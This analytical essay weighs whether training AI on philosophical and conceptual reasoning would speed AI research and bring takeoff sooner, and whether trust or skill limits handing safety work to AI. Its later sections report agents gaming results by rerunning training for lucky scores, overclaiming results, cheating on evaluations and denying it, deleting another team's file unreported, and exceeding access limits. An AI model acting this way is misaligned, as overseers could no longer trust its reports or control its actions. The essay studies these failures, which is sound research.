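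This explanation is slightly worrying for supporters of conceptual training, because models have also read a huge number of machine learning papers, and practice in judging philosophical arguments might bring out some ability to judge research. But all three studies trained models on questions with checkable answers. Logic puzzles and competition mathematics both require long chains of exact steps, while judging whether an objection to utilitarianism matters requires a different kind of reasoning. The studies show that transfer between subjects can be large or close to zero, but they give little basis for predicting how much training in philosophy would carry over to AI research.

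### Why philosophy might be separable

The test maker's main argument for separability is that philosophy includes many normative questions, which are about what we should do or value, while AI R&D consists mostly of questions that lead to predictions, such as whether a change to the training method will reduce errors or whether it will still work on a model ten times larger. A model could learn to argue much better about what an AI should value without getting any better at predicting the result of an experiment. He thinks the argument applies most clearly to subjects where there may be no facts to discover, such as moral philosophy, the foundations of decision theory and what alignment should aim at.

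This argument seems right about what a model knows, but less convincing about how it reasons. A model that learns to notice when an objection misses the point might also notice when an experiment measures the wrong thing. Some safety questions also require predictions, such as whether a method for preventing scheming will work on a smarter model. Training on moral philosophy alone should therefore have smaller side effects than training on the full range of conceptual questions, but it would leave out much of what an AI would need for a handoff.

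He also suggests that a model may have a skill but fail to use it in an unfamiliar setting. A model that has never had to do complicated mathematics while reading about consciousness might make elementary mistakes when the subject comes up, and a few examples might be enough to fix this, because it can already do the mathematics. While working on the decision theory questions, his team sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 justify a choice by saying that 0 is greater than 1. He doesn't remember the models making such mistakes elsewhere. Training that fixed this would make them better at decision theory but no better at arithmetic.

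The test maker makes a similar point by comparing conceptual reasoning with Ainu, an indigenous language of northern Japan with very few living speakers. The critic had argued that it is hard to believe three things at once: outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning, it overlaps with the skills AI companies want, and the companies have already found all the easy improvements to those skills. The test maker replies that all three could be true of Ainu.

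Suppose one of those speakers wants AI models to debate ethics in Ainu. The speaker could probably make the models much better at it by supplying recordings and texts. Debating ethics in Ainu has a lot in common with debating ethics in English, but the recordings would hardly improve the models' debates in English, because the models can already debate and only lacked the Ainu language.

The comparison shows that two tasks can overlap heavily without improvement in one improving the other. Whether it does depends on which part of the task the training improves. If models already reason well and only need to learn how to apply this to philosophy, conceptual training is like teaching them Ainu, because it adds a skill that AI R&D doesn't need. If they reason badly whenever they can't check an answer, the training would have to improve that reasoning, which AI R&D also needs.

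The Qwen experiment somewhat supports the comparison, since a few hundred ratings seem too few to teach a model a new kind of reasoning. However, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that most of the gain came from rejecting weak critiques, mainly model-written ones, which Qwen may have overrated before because they sounded fluent and confident. Learning not to overrate weak but fluent writing could also help a model judge research proposals, many of which other models will write.

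### Whether philosophy would make AI more creative

The test maker doesn't share the critic's fear that conceptual training would make AI creative enough to invent new model designs. He sees no special connection between creativity and philosophy. Mathematicians and engineers need creativity too, and he thinks reinforcement learning with checkable answers is a much better way to teach it.

His reason is that creative solutions are rare. When a program can check the answers, a developer can let a model make a huge number of attempts and reward the few clever ideas that work, which the model would otherwise almost never produce. In philosophy, a developer can't reliably tell a brilliant new idea from a confused one.

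Suppose one attempt in a million contains a brilliant idea, and a judge recognises every brilliant idea but also mistakes one bad attempt in a thousand for a brilliant one. Out of a billion attempts, the judge would reward 1,000 brilliant ones and about a million bad ones. Because only about 0.1 percent of the rewards would go to brilliant ideas, the model would mostly learn to fool the judge. A program that made no mistakes would reward only the 1,000 brilliant attempts.

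The test maker concludes that if he wanted to make AI creative at AI R&D, he would train on philosophy last, except for steps that take very little effort, such as including LessWrong posts in a model's initial training. He thinks the same reasoning applies to some training methods. Having an AI grade arguments may be the best option in philosophy, but a company that can check its results with a program has little reason to use that method. If so, a company would gain less from copying the methods than the critic fears.

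This is a strong argument where attempts are easy to check, as when an AI tries to make code run faster. It is weaker for the inventions the critic has in mind. To learn whether a new model design works at full size, a company may have to train a large model, so it can't try a billion designs and has to choose a few using small experiments and argument. A judge that is right somewhat more often than chance could be valuable there, even if it is far too unreliable to train on.

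### What happened when AI agents tried to do AI research

How much this matters depends on what currently holds AI back in AI R&D. Two studies from 2026 give fairly detailed evidence. In both, AI agents worked on a research problem that people had already solved, without seeing the solution.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new way to improve a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

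OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol invented a method that produced 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. The method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from breaking the rules. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although the model wrote that it did. Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic can do, since the company deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI R&D.

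In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked some of the papers' human authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and 3,000 dollars of model usage for each question, plus a separate budget for experiments.

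The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the human researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas were good and resembled the researchers' own early approaches, but the agents tested them badly and gave up on the more ambitious ones too soon. The agent studying personas planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but settled on an approach after five.

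Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own agent software, had most of the same problems. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six newer models also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees on the organisation's own tasks. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

These results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The failures are still useful evidence about which skills models lacked in 2026.

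### Which failures were conceptual

Better conceptual reasoning would probably have prevented some of these failures, but not all of them:

| What the agents did | Study | Would better conceptual reasoning have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Decided that no solution existed after a few attempts failed | Kirgis and colleagues | Probably |
| Gave serious and minor criticisms similar weight | Kirgis and colleagues | Probably |
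| Kept revising a failing approach instead of starting again | Kirgis and colleagues | Perhaps |
| Failed to match a method they already knew | Owen and Bye | Perhaps |
| Stopped with more than half of the money for model use unspent | Kirgis and colleagues | Probably not |
| Ignored explicit limits on the paper's length | Kirgis and colleagues | No |
| Repeated training runs to get a lucky score | Owen and Bye | No |

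The best evidence for the critic's view is how the agents handled criticism. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. One AI reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics couldn't show that the whole approach was hopeless. A human expert called the same inference "a huge leap". But the AI reviews listed the most damaging objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

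LMCA tests almost exactly this skill with its ratings of centrality and strength. An agent better at this might have realised that one objection was fatal and the others were details. So judging philosophical arguments and doing AI research do seem to overlap, at least in this part of the work.

But knowing that a paper is bad isn't enough to improve it. The agents never recommended accepting their own drafts when they reviewed them, yet they didn't start again. One had already rejected all six of its approaches with about 110 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or became locked into an early conclusion. Conceptual training might help a lot if the problem was bad reasoning, but the test maker's argument suggests it would do little to fix a lack of creativity.

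Kirgis and colleagues share the earlier worry that a reliable grader of research could speed up AI R&D. However, they tested the reviewers only on bad papers, so they can't tell whether the reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected anything. A conceptual judge that made such reviewers more accurate could speed up AI R&D even if it produced no creative ideas.

Owen and Bye provide better evidence for the other side. Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still didn't match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. These models didn't need to invent anything, but they struggled to carry out an existing idea. Doing that takes some conceptual skill, since a researcher has to work out whether a disappointing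 result means the idea or the code is wrong, but much of it is ordinary technical skill.

Dishonest reporting was a further obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and records of their reasoning show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Better conceptual reasoning wouldn't fix this, because the models already understood why it was misleading. People have to check everything such a model reports, which uses up much of the time it saves.

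### How much of research judgment comes from argument

Researchers often use the word "taste" for a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer argues that taste is now the main limit on how much AI can speed up research. This is an opinion piece about research in general, but it draws on a useful account of taste by Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda describes taste as partly quick intuitions and partly explicit reasons for thinking an idea will work, and says people build it by seeing the results of many research decisions.

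Conceptual training would mostly improve a model's explicit reasoning. It might teach a model to check whether an experiment could distinguish between two explanations, but it wouldn't teach it that a certain change usually makes training unstable, which people learn from experience. A company can give its AI far more of that experience, because the company has the results of thousands of its own experiments, including unpublished failures.

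Iyer also describes a model by two METR researchers that compares research to picking apples. An AI agent can pick all the apples up to a certain height, but running it again doesn't help it reach higher ones. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to advanced algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. If better judgment would let agents make harder improvements, even a little transfer could matter more than the calculation at the start suggests. If agents can't make those improvements because they are bad at carrying out difficult ideas, better judgment would help little.

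Unlike philosophy, AI R&D also requires experiments, which take time and scarce computing power. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives as one reason for optimism about AI philosophers that they don't need to interact with the physical world. Better judgment can reduce the number of wasted experiments, but researchers still have to run the rest. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, which AI already does well, the conceptual weaknesses they found in AI may not be holding back AI R&D much.

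The evidence suggests that better judgment of arguments would help AI R&D somewhat, probably by improving how experiments are chosen and interpreted. It doesn't support the idea that conceptual reasoning is the only missing skill. Nearly all of this is inferred from agents' mistakes, though, and a direct test would be much better.

### A direct test

Researchers could train one copy of a model on rated arguments and another copy on the same arguments with the ratings shuffled, so that both read the same text but only the first could learn good judgment. After confirming that the first copy had become better at judging new arguments, they would compare the two on AI R&D tasks.

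Training a third copy directly on judgments about AI experiments would make the result easier to interpret. Suppose this direct training raised accuracy at picking the better of two research proposals by 10 percentage points. If conceptual training raised accuracy by one point, it would have given a tenth of the benefit of direct training. If conceptual training raised it by seven or eight points, the critic would have a very strong case.

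If both copies wrote papers as bad as the ones Kirgis and colleagues describe, experts would reject them all and learn nothing about the difference between the copies. Epoch AI's test gives a more precise score, but each attempt uses thousands of hours of computing, and agents may repeat runs until they get lucky. It would take less computing to give each copy descriptions of two unpublished experiments and have it predict which gave the better result. This would also measure the skill that the critic expects to speed up AI R&D, because a company with too little computing power has to choose which experiments to run.

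The researchers could also measure how much each copy helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used randomly assigned models to work on the same problem, making a training program run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but the method works best for large differences. If conceptual training sped people up by only 5 percent, and the time they needed varied by about 30 percent from person to person, researchers would need more than 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. They would do better to start with automated tests and run trials with people only for effects that look large.

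One small experiment wouldn't be enough, because the effects of training may spread further to other skills when there is more of it. A few hundred ratings could have no visible effect on AI R&D even if a much larger dataset would have a significant one. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with different amounts of data and with larger models. They should also try both imitation and reinforcement learning, because the two had very different effects on other subjects in the mathematics experiments.

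Neither the critic nor the test maker cites an experiment like this. The closest is the Qwen experiment, but its researchers tested the trained model only on critiques, including reworded and translated ones. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged, so the researchers could easily give the test with pairs of experiments to both the original and trained models. This would be a useful but limited first check, because Qwen learned only to rate critiques with a single digit. A fuller test would need a model that had learned to produce good arguments. If the researchers go on to train models with the judge's ratings, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests, they could add AI R&D tasks to the evaluation.

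## Would outside work on these skills change when takeoff comes?

Even if conceptual training makes AI better at AI research, it brings takeoff forward only if companies wouldn't have made the same improvement just as soon. The Conceptual Reasoning Index comes from a tiny team, while the companies spend billions of dollars on making AI more capable. The size of the effect therefore depends on how far outside researchers are ahead of the companies.

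Suppose outside work makes AI R&D 5 percent faster, and companies would have found an equivalent improvement six months later. In those six months, they make as much progress as they would otherwise have made in 6.3 months. After that they would have had the improvement anyway, but they keep the head start of 0.3 months, so takeoff comes about nine days sooner. In general:

months lost = speed-up × months by which outsiders were ahead

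This probably overstates the loss, because some progress depends on new data centres, which won't open any sooner because the research is going well.

### What companies would do anyway

The test maker who replied to the LessWrong critic makes an argument of this kind. He told the critic that companies already try so hard to train general abilities such as AI R&D that outsiders can add very little. He has written a post about the argument, *A simple argument about capabilities externalities versus opportunity costs*, and says the Redwood team's autumn post also argues that the side effects are small compared with the benefits.

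He thinks this is also the best reason for outsiders not to work on making AI better at some parts of alignment research. Alignment researchers write code for experiments, set up their chips to get results quickly and do statistical analysis. AI that was better at these tasks would help safety, but companies already want it for AI R&D, so an outsider who worked on it would mostly be wasting time that could have gone to something companies neglect. The test maker considers this a much stronger objection than the risk of speeding up AI.

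He says the same about new general training techniques, such as reinforcement pretraining, which uses reinforcement learning in a model's initial training. If it works, he expects other researchers or a future version of Claude to discover it.

If a skill is valuable for AI R&D, companies are probably training it already, so outside work on it does little good or harm. Outside work can do a lot of good on skills that are useful for safety but worth little to companies, without speeding up AI R&D much. On this view, outsiders are unlikely to cause a large acceleration by accident.

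The argument is incomplete, because being early by only a few months limits the benefit as well as the harm. If companies would have trained the same skill six months later, safety researchers also get it only six months sooner. The argument favours conceptual training only if companies would be slower to develop the part that helps safety than the part that helps AI R&D. Suppose they would have found a 5 percent improvement in AI R&D within three months but wouldn't have made AI good at alignment philosophy for another year. Takeoff then comes about five days sooner, and safety researchers get AI that is good at alignment philosophy a year sooner. If companies would have taken a year to develop both, takeoff comes 18 days sooner for the same benefit.

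Conjecture rejects the idea that advancing capabilities matters little if others will probably do the same work soon after. One problem is that many groups can reason this way at once. If 20 teams each bring takeoff forward by nine days and the effects add up, takeoff comes about six months sooner. Some of the teams' work would probably overlap, but no team could tell the total from its own small contribution.

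Conjecture also rejects the argument that people should advance capabilities to avoid an overhang, a store of unused potential that somebody could release suddenly. A supporter of conceptual training might argue that companies should fix AI's poor judgment early, because AI R&D could jump ahead suddenly if they fixed it only after everything else had improved. This argument depends on the critic's belief that poor judgment is holding AI R&D back a great deal, so anyone who uses it has to accept that conceptual training could bring takeoff much closer.

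This work may also not be entirely outside the companies. According to MATS's short profile *Caspar Oesterheld*, Oesterheld has done much of his work on conceptual reasoning in collaboration with Anthropic. Since Anthropic was interested enough to help, it might later have built something similar on its own, which would shorten the team's head start. But the collaboration also lets useful results reach one of the strongest developers quickly, whereas companies might never use a dataset from a team without such connections.

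The counterfactual argument is less reassuring for dangerous skills that companies neglect, because outsiders have the most influence over those skills. If williawa is right about scheming, conceptual reasoning is one of them.

### Three claims that are hard to hold together

The LessWrong critic thinks supporters are inconsistent about how much outsiders can do. To justify the work, supporters say that companies are ignoring messy conceptual reasoning and that outsiders can improve it fairly easily. But when asked about side effects, they say that frontier AI is very hard to improve because companies have invested billions and already made all the easy gains.

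This is why the critic doubts that the three claims from the previous section can all be true. If outsiders can readily improve conceptual reasoning, and it overlaps with the skills companies want, outsiders should be able to find easy improvements that companies want and have missed. The critic accepts that outsiders may not be able to readily improve conceptual reasoning, in which case the work would fail and do no harm beyond using up money and time. Supporters could instead deny the overlap, but the critic doesn't think anyone can separate the two kinds of skill cleanly.

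williawa doesn't think failure would be harmless, and expects the work both to miss its own goal of better conceptual reasoning and to bring scheming forward.

The test maker believes all three claims. He says it is often easy to make models much better at fairly narrow philosophical tasks, even just by prompting. The easy improvements may lie outside the overlap, as in his comparison with Ainu.

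This reply works logically, but it limits what supporters can promise. The AI that Greenblatt and Stastny want for a handoff needs a lot of general judgment. If the easy improvements lie outside general judgment, outsiders can make AI a better moral philosopher but will find it hard to give it that judgment. If supporters say that outsiders can improve general judgment too, they return to the inconsistency the critic describes, because it seems hard to promise both a large improvement in general judgment and a negligible effect on AI R&D.

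Supporters can still argue that safety work depends more on judgment than AI R&D does. On its home page, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, Redwood Research describes its autumn post as making the case that alignment and other important work need especially strong conceptual reasoning. If work that depends on judgment takes up 60 percent of the time in alignment research and 20 percent in AI R&D, making that work 10 percent faster would speed up alignment research by 5.8 percent and AI R&D by 1.9 percent. This is a better defence than claiming there is no overlap, but supporters who use it have to accept that AI R&D will speed up somewhat.

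The critic adds that developers of open models may have more easy improvements left to make, and that advancing those models could be dangerous too. The Qwen experiment, which improved a small open model cheaply, makes this plausible. Improving a model that is well behind wouldn't bring forward a takeoff that starts at the leading company, but it could help a rival catch up, leaving the leading company with less of the lead time it needs for a careful handoff.

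### Have companies neglected judgment?

AI agents were weak at judgment in 2026. METR reported this in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March, which Cooper and colleagues cite. In November, Hong's study of six newer models for Epoch AI found that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference is worrying in a model that has to choose between research proposals.

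Hong's results also suggest that judgment doesn't simply follow from general ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. But when people graded the models' work against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The tasks test more than judgment, so judgment can't explain the whole difference. Still, a company whose model matches a rival's on benchmarks may have a lot of room to improve it at open-ended work.

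Companies may be trying hard to improve judgment and failing, so none of this shows that they neglect it. Customers would pay for an AI that can tell which findings matter, and companies need one for their own research. There is stronger evidence that they neglect philosophy. Capabilities researchers expressed doubts about philosophy datasets to the test maker, and if companies share those doubts, they are unlikely to build such datasets for commercial reasons.

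Yet conceptual scores have kept rising without any known effort by companies to raise them. Companies don't reveal everything they train on, so some may have worked on these skills deliberately, but that would also mean they depended less on outsiders.

The trend gives a rough idea of how far ahead outsiders could get. If LMCA starts to saturate around August 2027, as its makers loosely estimate, someone who could raise the best models' scores to the ceiling in December 2026 would be about eight months ahead of ordinary development. Closing only half the remaining gap would put them about four months ahead. The estimate is shaky because it rests on less than two years of scores, and it covers only the ability to judge short arguments. Ordinary development may take much longer to produce AI that can do original conceptual research, so outsiders could get further ahead there.

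I can't confidently put a single number on neglect from this evidence, but a head start of several months to a year seems more plausible than one of several years.

### How takeoff models treat research judgment

The effect on takeoff also depends on how much judgment contributes to research progress, which forecasting models treat differently. Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, models research progress using thinking work, done by people or AI, and computing power for experiments, with no separate input for judgment. Better judgment would count as more or better thinking work, which is worth less without enough computing power for experiments.

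The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2040*, published a model in December 2025 that treats judgment as a separate factor called "research taste". In this model, coding work and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from them, so a company with better taste can learn more from the same number of experiments.

In a simplified calculation, the speedup from conceptual training depends on how judgment is modeled. Suppose the training makes AI 10 percent better at choosing and interpreting experiments. If judgment multiplies the value of every experiment, research goes 10 percent faster. If judgment counts as extra thinking work, and progress is proportional to thinking work to the power of 0.4, research goes about 4 percent faster (1.1^0.4 ≈ 1.04). If the company already has far more thinking work than its computing power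 can support, the gain may be less than 1 percent.

For the last case, the table uses a formula in which thinking work (*L*) and computing power (*C*) can't easily replace each other, so that progress is 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*). With ten units of thinking work and one of computing power, 10 percent more thinking work raises progress by only 0.8 percent.

| How better judgment affects research | Research speed-up | Takeoff sooner if outsiders are 3 months ahead | Takeoff sooner if outsiders are 12 months ahead |
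|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every experiment more valuable | 10% | 9 days | 37 days |
| Adds thinking work | 4% | 4 days | 14 days |
| Adds thinking work when computing power is scarce | 0.8% | 1 day | 3 days |

The figures are illustrative and don't come from running either published model. In them, the forecast moves by between a day and about five weeks, depending on assumptions that nobody has tested well.

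If each step towards more capable AI takes 5 percent less time, the whole path also takes 5 percent less time, even though better AI helps build better AI. In symbols, if capability *A* grows at the rate *f*(*A*), multiplying that rate by 1 + *g* divides the time to reach any level by 1 + *g*, whatever the form of *f*. A permanent speed-up of 5 percent therefore shortens a 20-month path to about 19 months, with or without an intelligence explosion at the end.

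The calculation doesn't hold if poor judgment is the last obstacle to takeoff. Suppose AI can do everything in AI R&D except choose the experiments, and takeoff can't begin until it can do that too. If outsiders solve this problem eight months early, they bring takeoff forward by eight months. The critic's worry is therefore most serious if judgment is one of the last things AI needs in order to do research without people, even if small improvements in judgment make hardly any difference before then.

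### What the current pace suggests

AI R&D sped up considerably in 2026, while AI's judgment was still poor. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November and found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range about 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI R&D, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

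METR also analysed figures that OpenAI published in November on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (in this case, OpenAI's own code) after its initial training. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is further evidence that research had sped up, though it doesn't mean that AI was becoming more useful seven times as fast.

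These results are evidence against the idea that poor AI judgment was severely slowing companies down in 2026. Companies still got much faster, presumably because people supplied the judgment while AI did a growing share of the other work.

That arrangement may not last. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The more of the work AI leads, the more its judgment matters. If better judgment made AI-led work 10 percent faster, the work as a whole would go about 2.4 percent faster with AI leading 26 percent of it, and about 7.8 percent faster with AI leading 80 percent. A dataset that hardly affects AI R&D today could therefore have a larger effect a year from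 now.

On the other hand, outside work may have little time left to bring takeoff forward. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Suppose takeoff is 12 months away, and outsiders and a company need eight months to build a dataset and train on it. A 5 percent speed-up over the remaining four months would bring takeoff forward by about six days. The training could still shorten takeoff itself. If companies hadn't caught up by then, a six-month takeoff would be about nine days shorter.

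Even a few days matter more when so few remain, but the uncertainty about the pace of progress is far larger. Progress that used to take a year takes about nine months at METR's lower figure and four at its higher one. Unless judgment turns out to be the last obstacle, a small team's work will probably have a tiny effect compared with this five-month difference.

### What would show that outside work had changed the timing

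For the same reason, nobody could detect a 5 percent speed-up by looking at how fast AI is improving. The evidence would have to come from the steps between the dataset and the faster research.

An early sign of an effect would be a jump in conceptual scores at companies that used the data, without a similar jump elsewhere. Anthropic is the obvious company to watch because its staff worked on the index. If its models pulled ahead on newly written arguments but not on general benchmarks, the work would probably have had some effect. If models from companies without access to the data improved just as quickly, ordinary development would be a better explanation.

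Higher conceptual scores would show an effect on takeoff only if the same models also got better at the judgments that AI R&D needs, such as picking out the key findings on Epoch AI's tasks. If they improved a lot at rating philosophical arguments but still rated their own work above better work by people, that would support the test maker's view that the side effects are small.

Companies could provide much stronger evidence from their own records. They could report whether they trained on conceptual data, compare a model trained with it to one trained without it, and say how many of the first model's experiments were useful. They could also record when their own teams planned to do similar work, to help show how far ahead the outsiders were. Outside work would have saved very little time for a company that had already scheduled the same training for the following month, but it might account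 for the whole improvement at a company that had dropped its plans because it didn't know how to grade the arguments.

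## Is skill or trustworthiness the obstacle to handoff?

Making AI good at conceptual research a few months sooner helps only if people then let it do the research. The LessWrong critic doubts that they should. Current models flatter users, are sometimes dishonest, and can drift from the character their developers trained into them. The critic expects more such failures as companies train models in increasingly strange ways, and thinks some models may even develop harmful goals. An AI could then be excellent at alignment research but not trustworthy enough to do it.

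The critic agrees that a handoff requires both skill and trustworthiness, but expects skill to emerge anyway as models improve. The critic therefore thinks someone who wants a handoff to go well should work on trustworthiness directly. This would be at least as useful as conceptual training, even if that training had no effect on AI R&D. However, the critic isn't certain that a lack of trust will be the obstacle.

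Carlsmith partly agrees. In his essay on philosophy, he distinguishes an AI's ability to reason in ways people would endorse from its disposition to do so. He worries more about the disposition, because he expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability by default. For example, an AI that is much better than people at predicting how they will react must constantly decide which ways of persuading them are fair and which are manipulative. It often can't ask them, because the way it words the question may determine the answer. It might also know exactly which methods people would reject and not care. But Carlsmith adds that it may matter quite a bit when the ability arrives, since people will use earlier and weaker systems for safety work. The case for conceptual training is largely about timing, so it is compatible with his view.

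### An assistant needs less trust than a successor

The test maker replies that more skilled models are already more useful. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful for experimental alignment research than Opus 4.1 was, and he thinks fairly ordinary work could bring a similar improvement in how much models help with conceptual research. This assumes that models stay about as aligned as they are now.

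He is right about assistance, but the critic is talking about handoff. Suppose an AI lists 20 objections to a safety plan, and five of them are nonsense. A researcher who reads the list loses an hour on the bad ones and keeps the other 15. If nobody reads the list and the AI changes the plan itself, all five mistakes go into the plan, which could be disastrous.

In another online discussion, one participant guessed that AIs able to do week-long machine learning tasks, but without interesting ideas, could speed up safety work 5 to 10 times. He added that deferring to AI requires much more. Another participant replied that such a speed-up is possible only if tasks like these make up more than 90 percent of the work, and doubted that they do. If he is right, even a very useful assistant must be good at the remaining conceptual work. A lack of skill could then limit how much AI helps before a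 handoff, although whether the handoff should happen still depends on trust.

### When a better grader is the cure

The test maker also replies that many kinds of misalignment can be fixed with what looks like ordinary capabilities work, such as making AI graders harder to fool. For example, a bad grader can produce an AI that seems dishonest.

Suppose an AI can find a good argument for 20 percent of hard questions. Its grader approves 80 percent of good arguments and 30 percent of fluent but wrong ones, and gives no reward for "I don't know". An AI that answers only when it has a good argument wins approval on 16 percent of the questions. One that also bluffs on the rest wins approval on 40 percent, so training teaches the AI to bluff. A better grader that still approves 80 percent of good arguments but only 2 percent of wrong ones cuts the bluffer's total to 17.6 percent, which is still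 more than 16. The incentive to bluff disappears only if admitting ignorance earns more than a bluff does on average. If "I don't know" earns 5 percent of the full reward, the honest AI's total rises to 20 percent, above the bluffer's 17.6.

Better graders could therefore prevent a lot of slop, but only as far as they can tell good arguments from bad ones. A participant in the same discussion objected that training an AI to look careful about its beliefs still produces slop, because telling real care from the appearance of it takes time and expertise. Even a perfect grader wouldn't expose a scheming AI.

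### Cheating that testers can detect

The broadest comparison of how often models cheat is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

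| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models may be partly luck, but the difference between 4 percent and 60 percent isn't. Models from the same company also differ a great deal. This supports the test maker's position because it suggests that developers can reduce this kind of cheating a lot without first solving alignment in general.

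But Gray Swan can count only the cheating its testers recognise. They can notice when an agent deletes another team's file, because the file is missing, but an agent that writes down the first plausible argument it thinks of and claims to have considered the alternatives leaves no such evidence. A low cheating score is therefore weak evidence of honest work on conceptual questions. A high score is more informative, because a model that cheats where people can catch it will probably not take more care where they can't.

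Telling models not to cheat helps, but not enough. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks without cheating. The strictest instructions listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and the instructions backfired for four models.

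*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Hacking tasks reward finding a way around obstacles, so models may cheat more on them than on other work. The denials seem more worrying for a handoff than the cheating itself, because if people can't check an argument, the AI's own account of how it reached its conclusion is one of the few other things they can rely on.

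A handoff would also involve a huge number of AI copies reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't seen any earlier work.

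Low cheating rates for single agents may therefore be a poor guide to how groups behave. If 100,000 copies worked on safety and 0.8 percent cheated on their own, that would be 800 copies, and others might imitate them. Conceptual research lacks the automatic checks in Vaid's tasks, so other copies might accept a careless argument and lower their own standards to match.

### What Claude did when it should have stopped

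Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude acted against its developers' intentions on real websites and systems. For example, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on the data it could access. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

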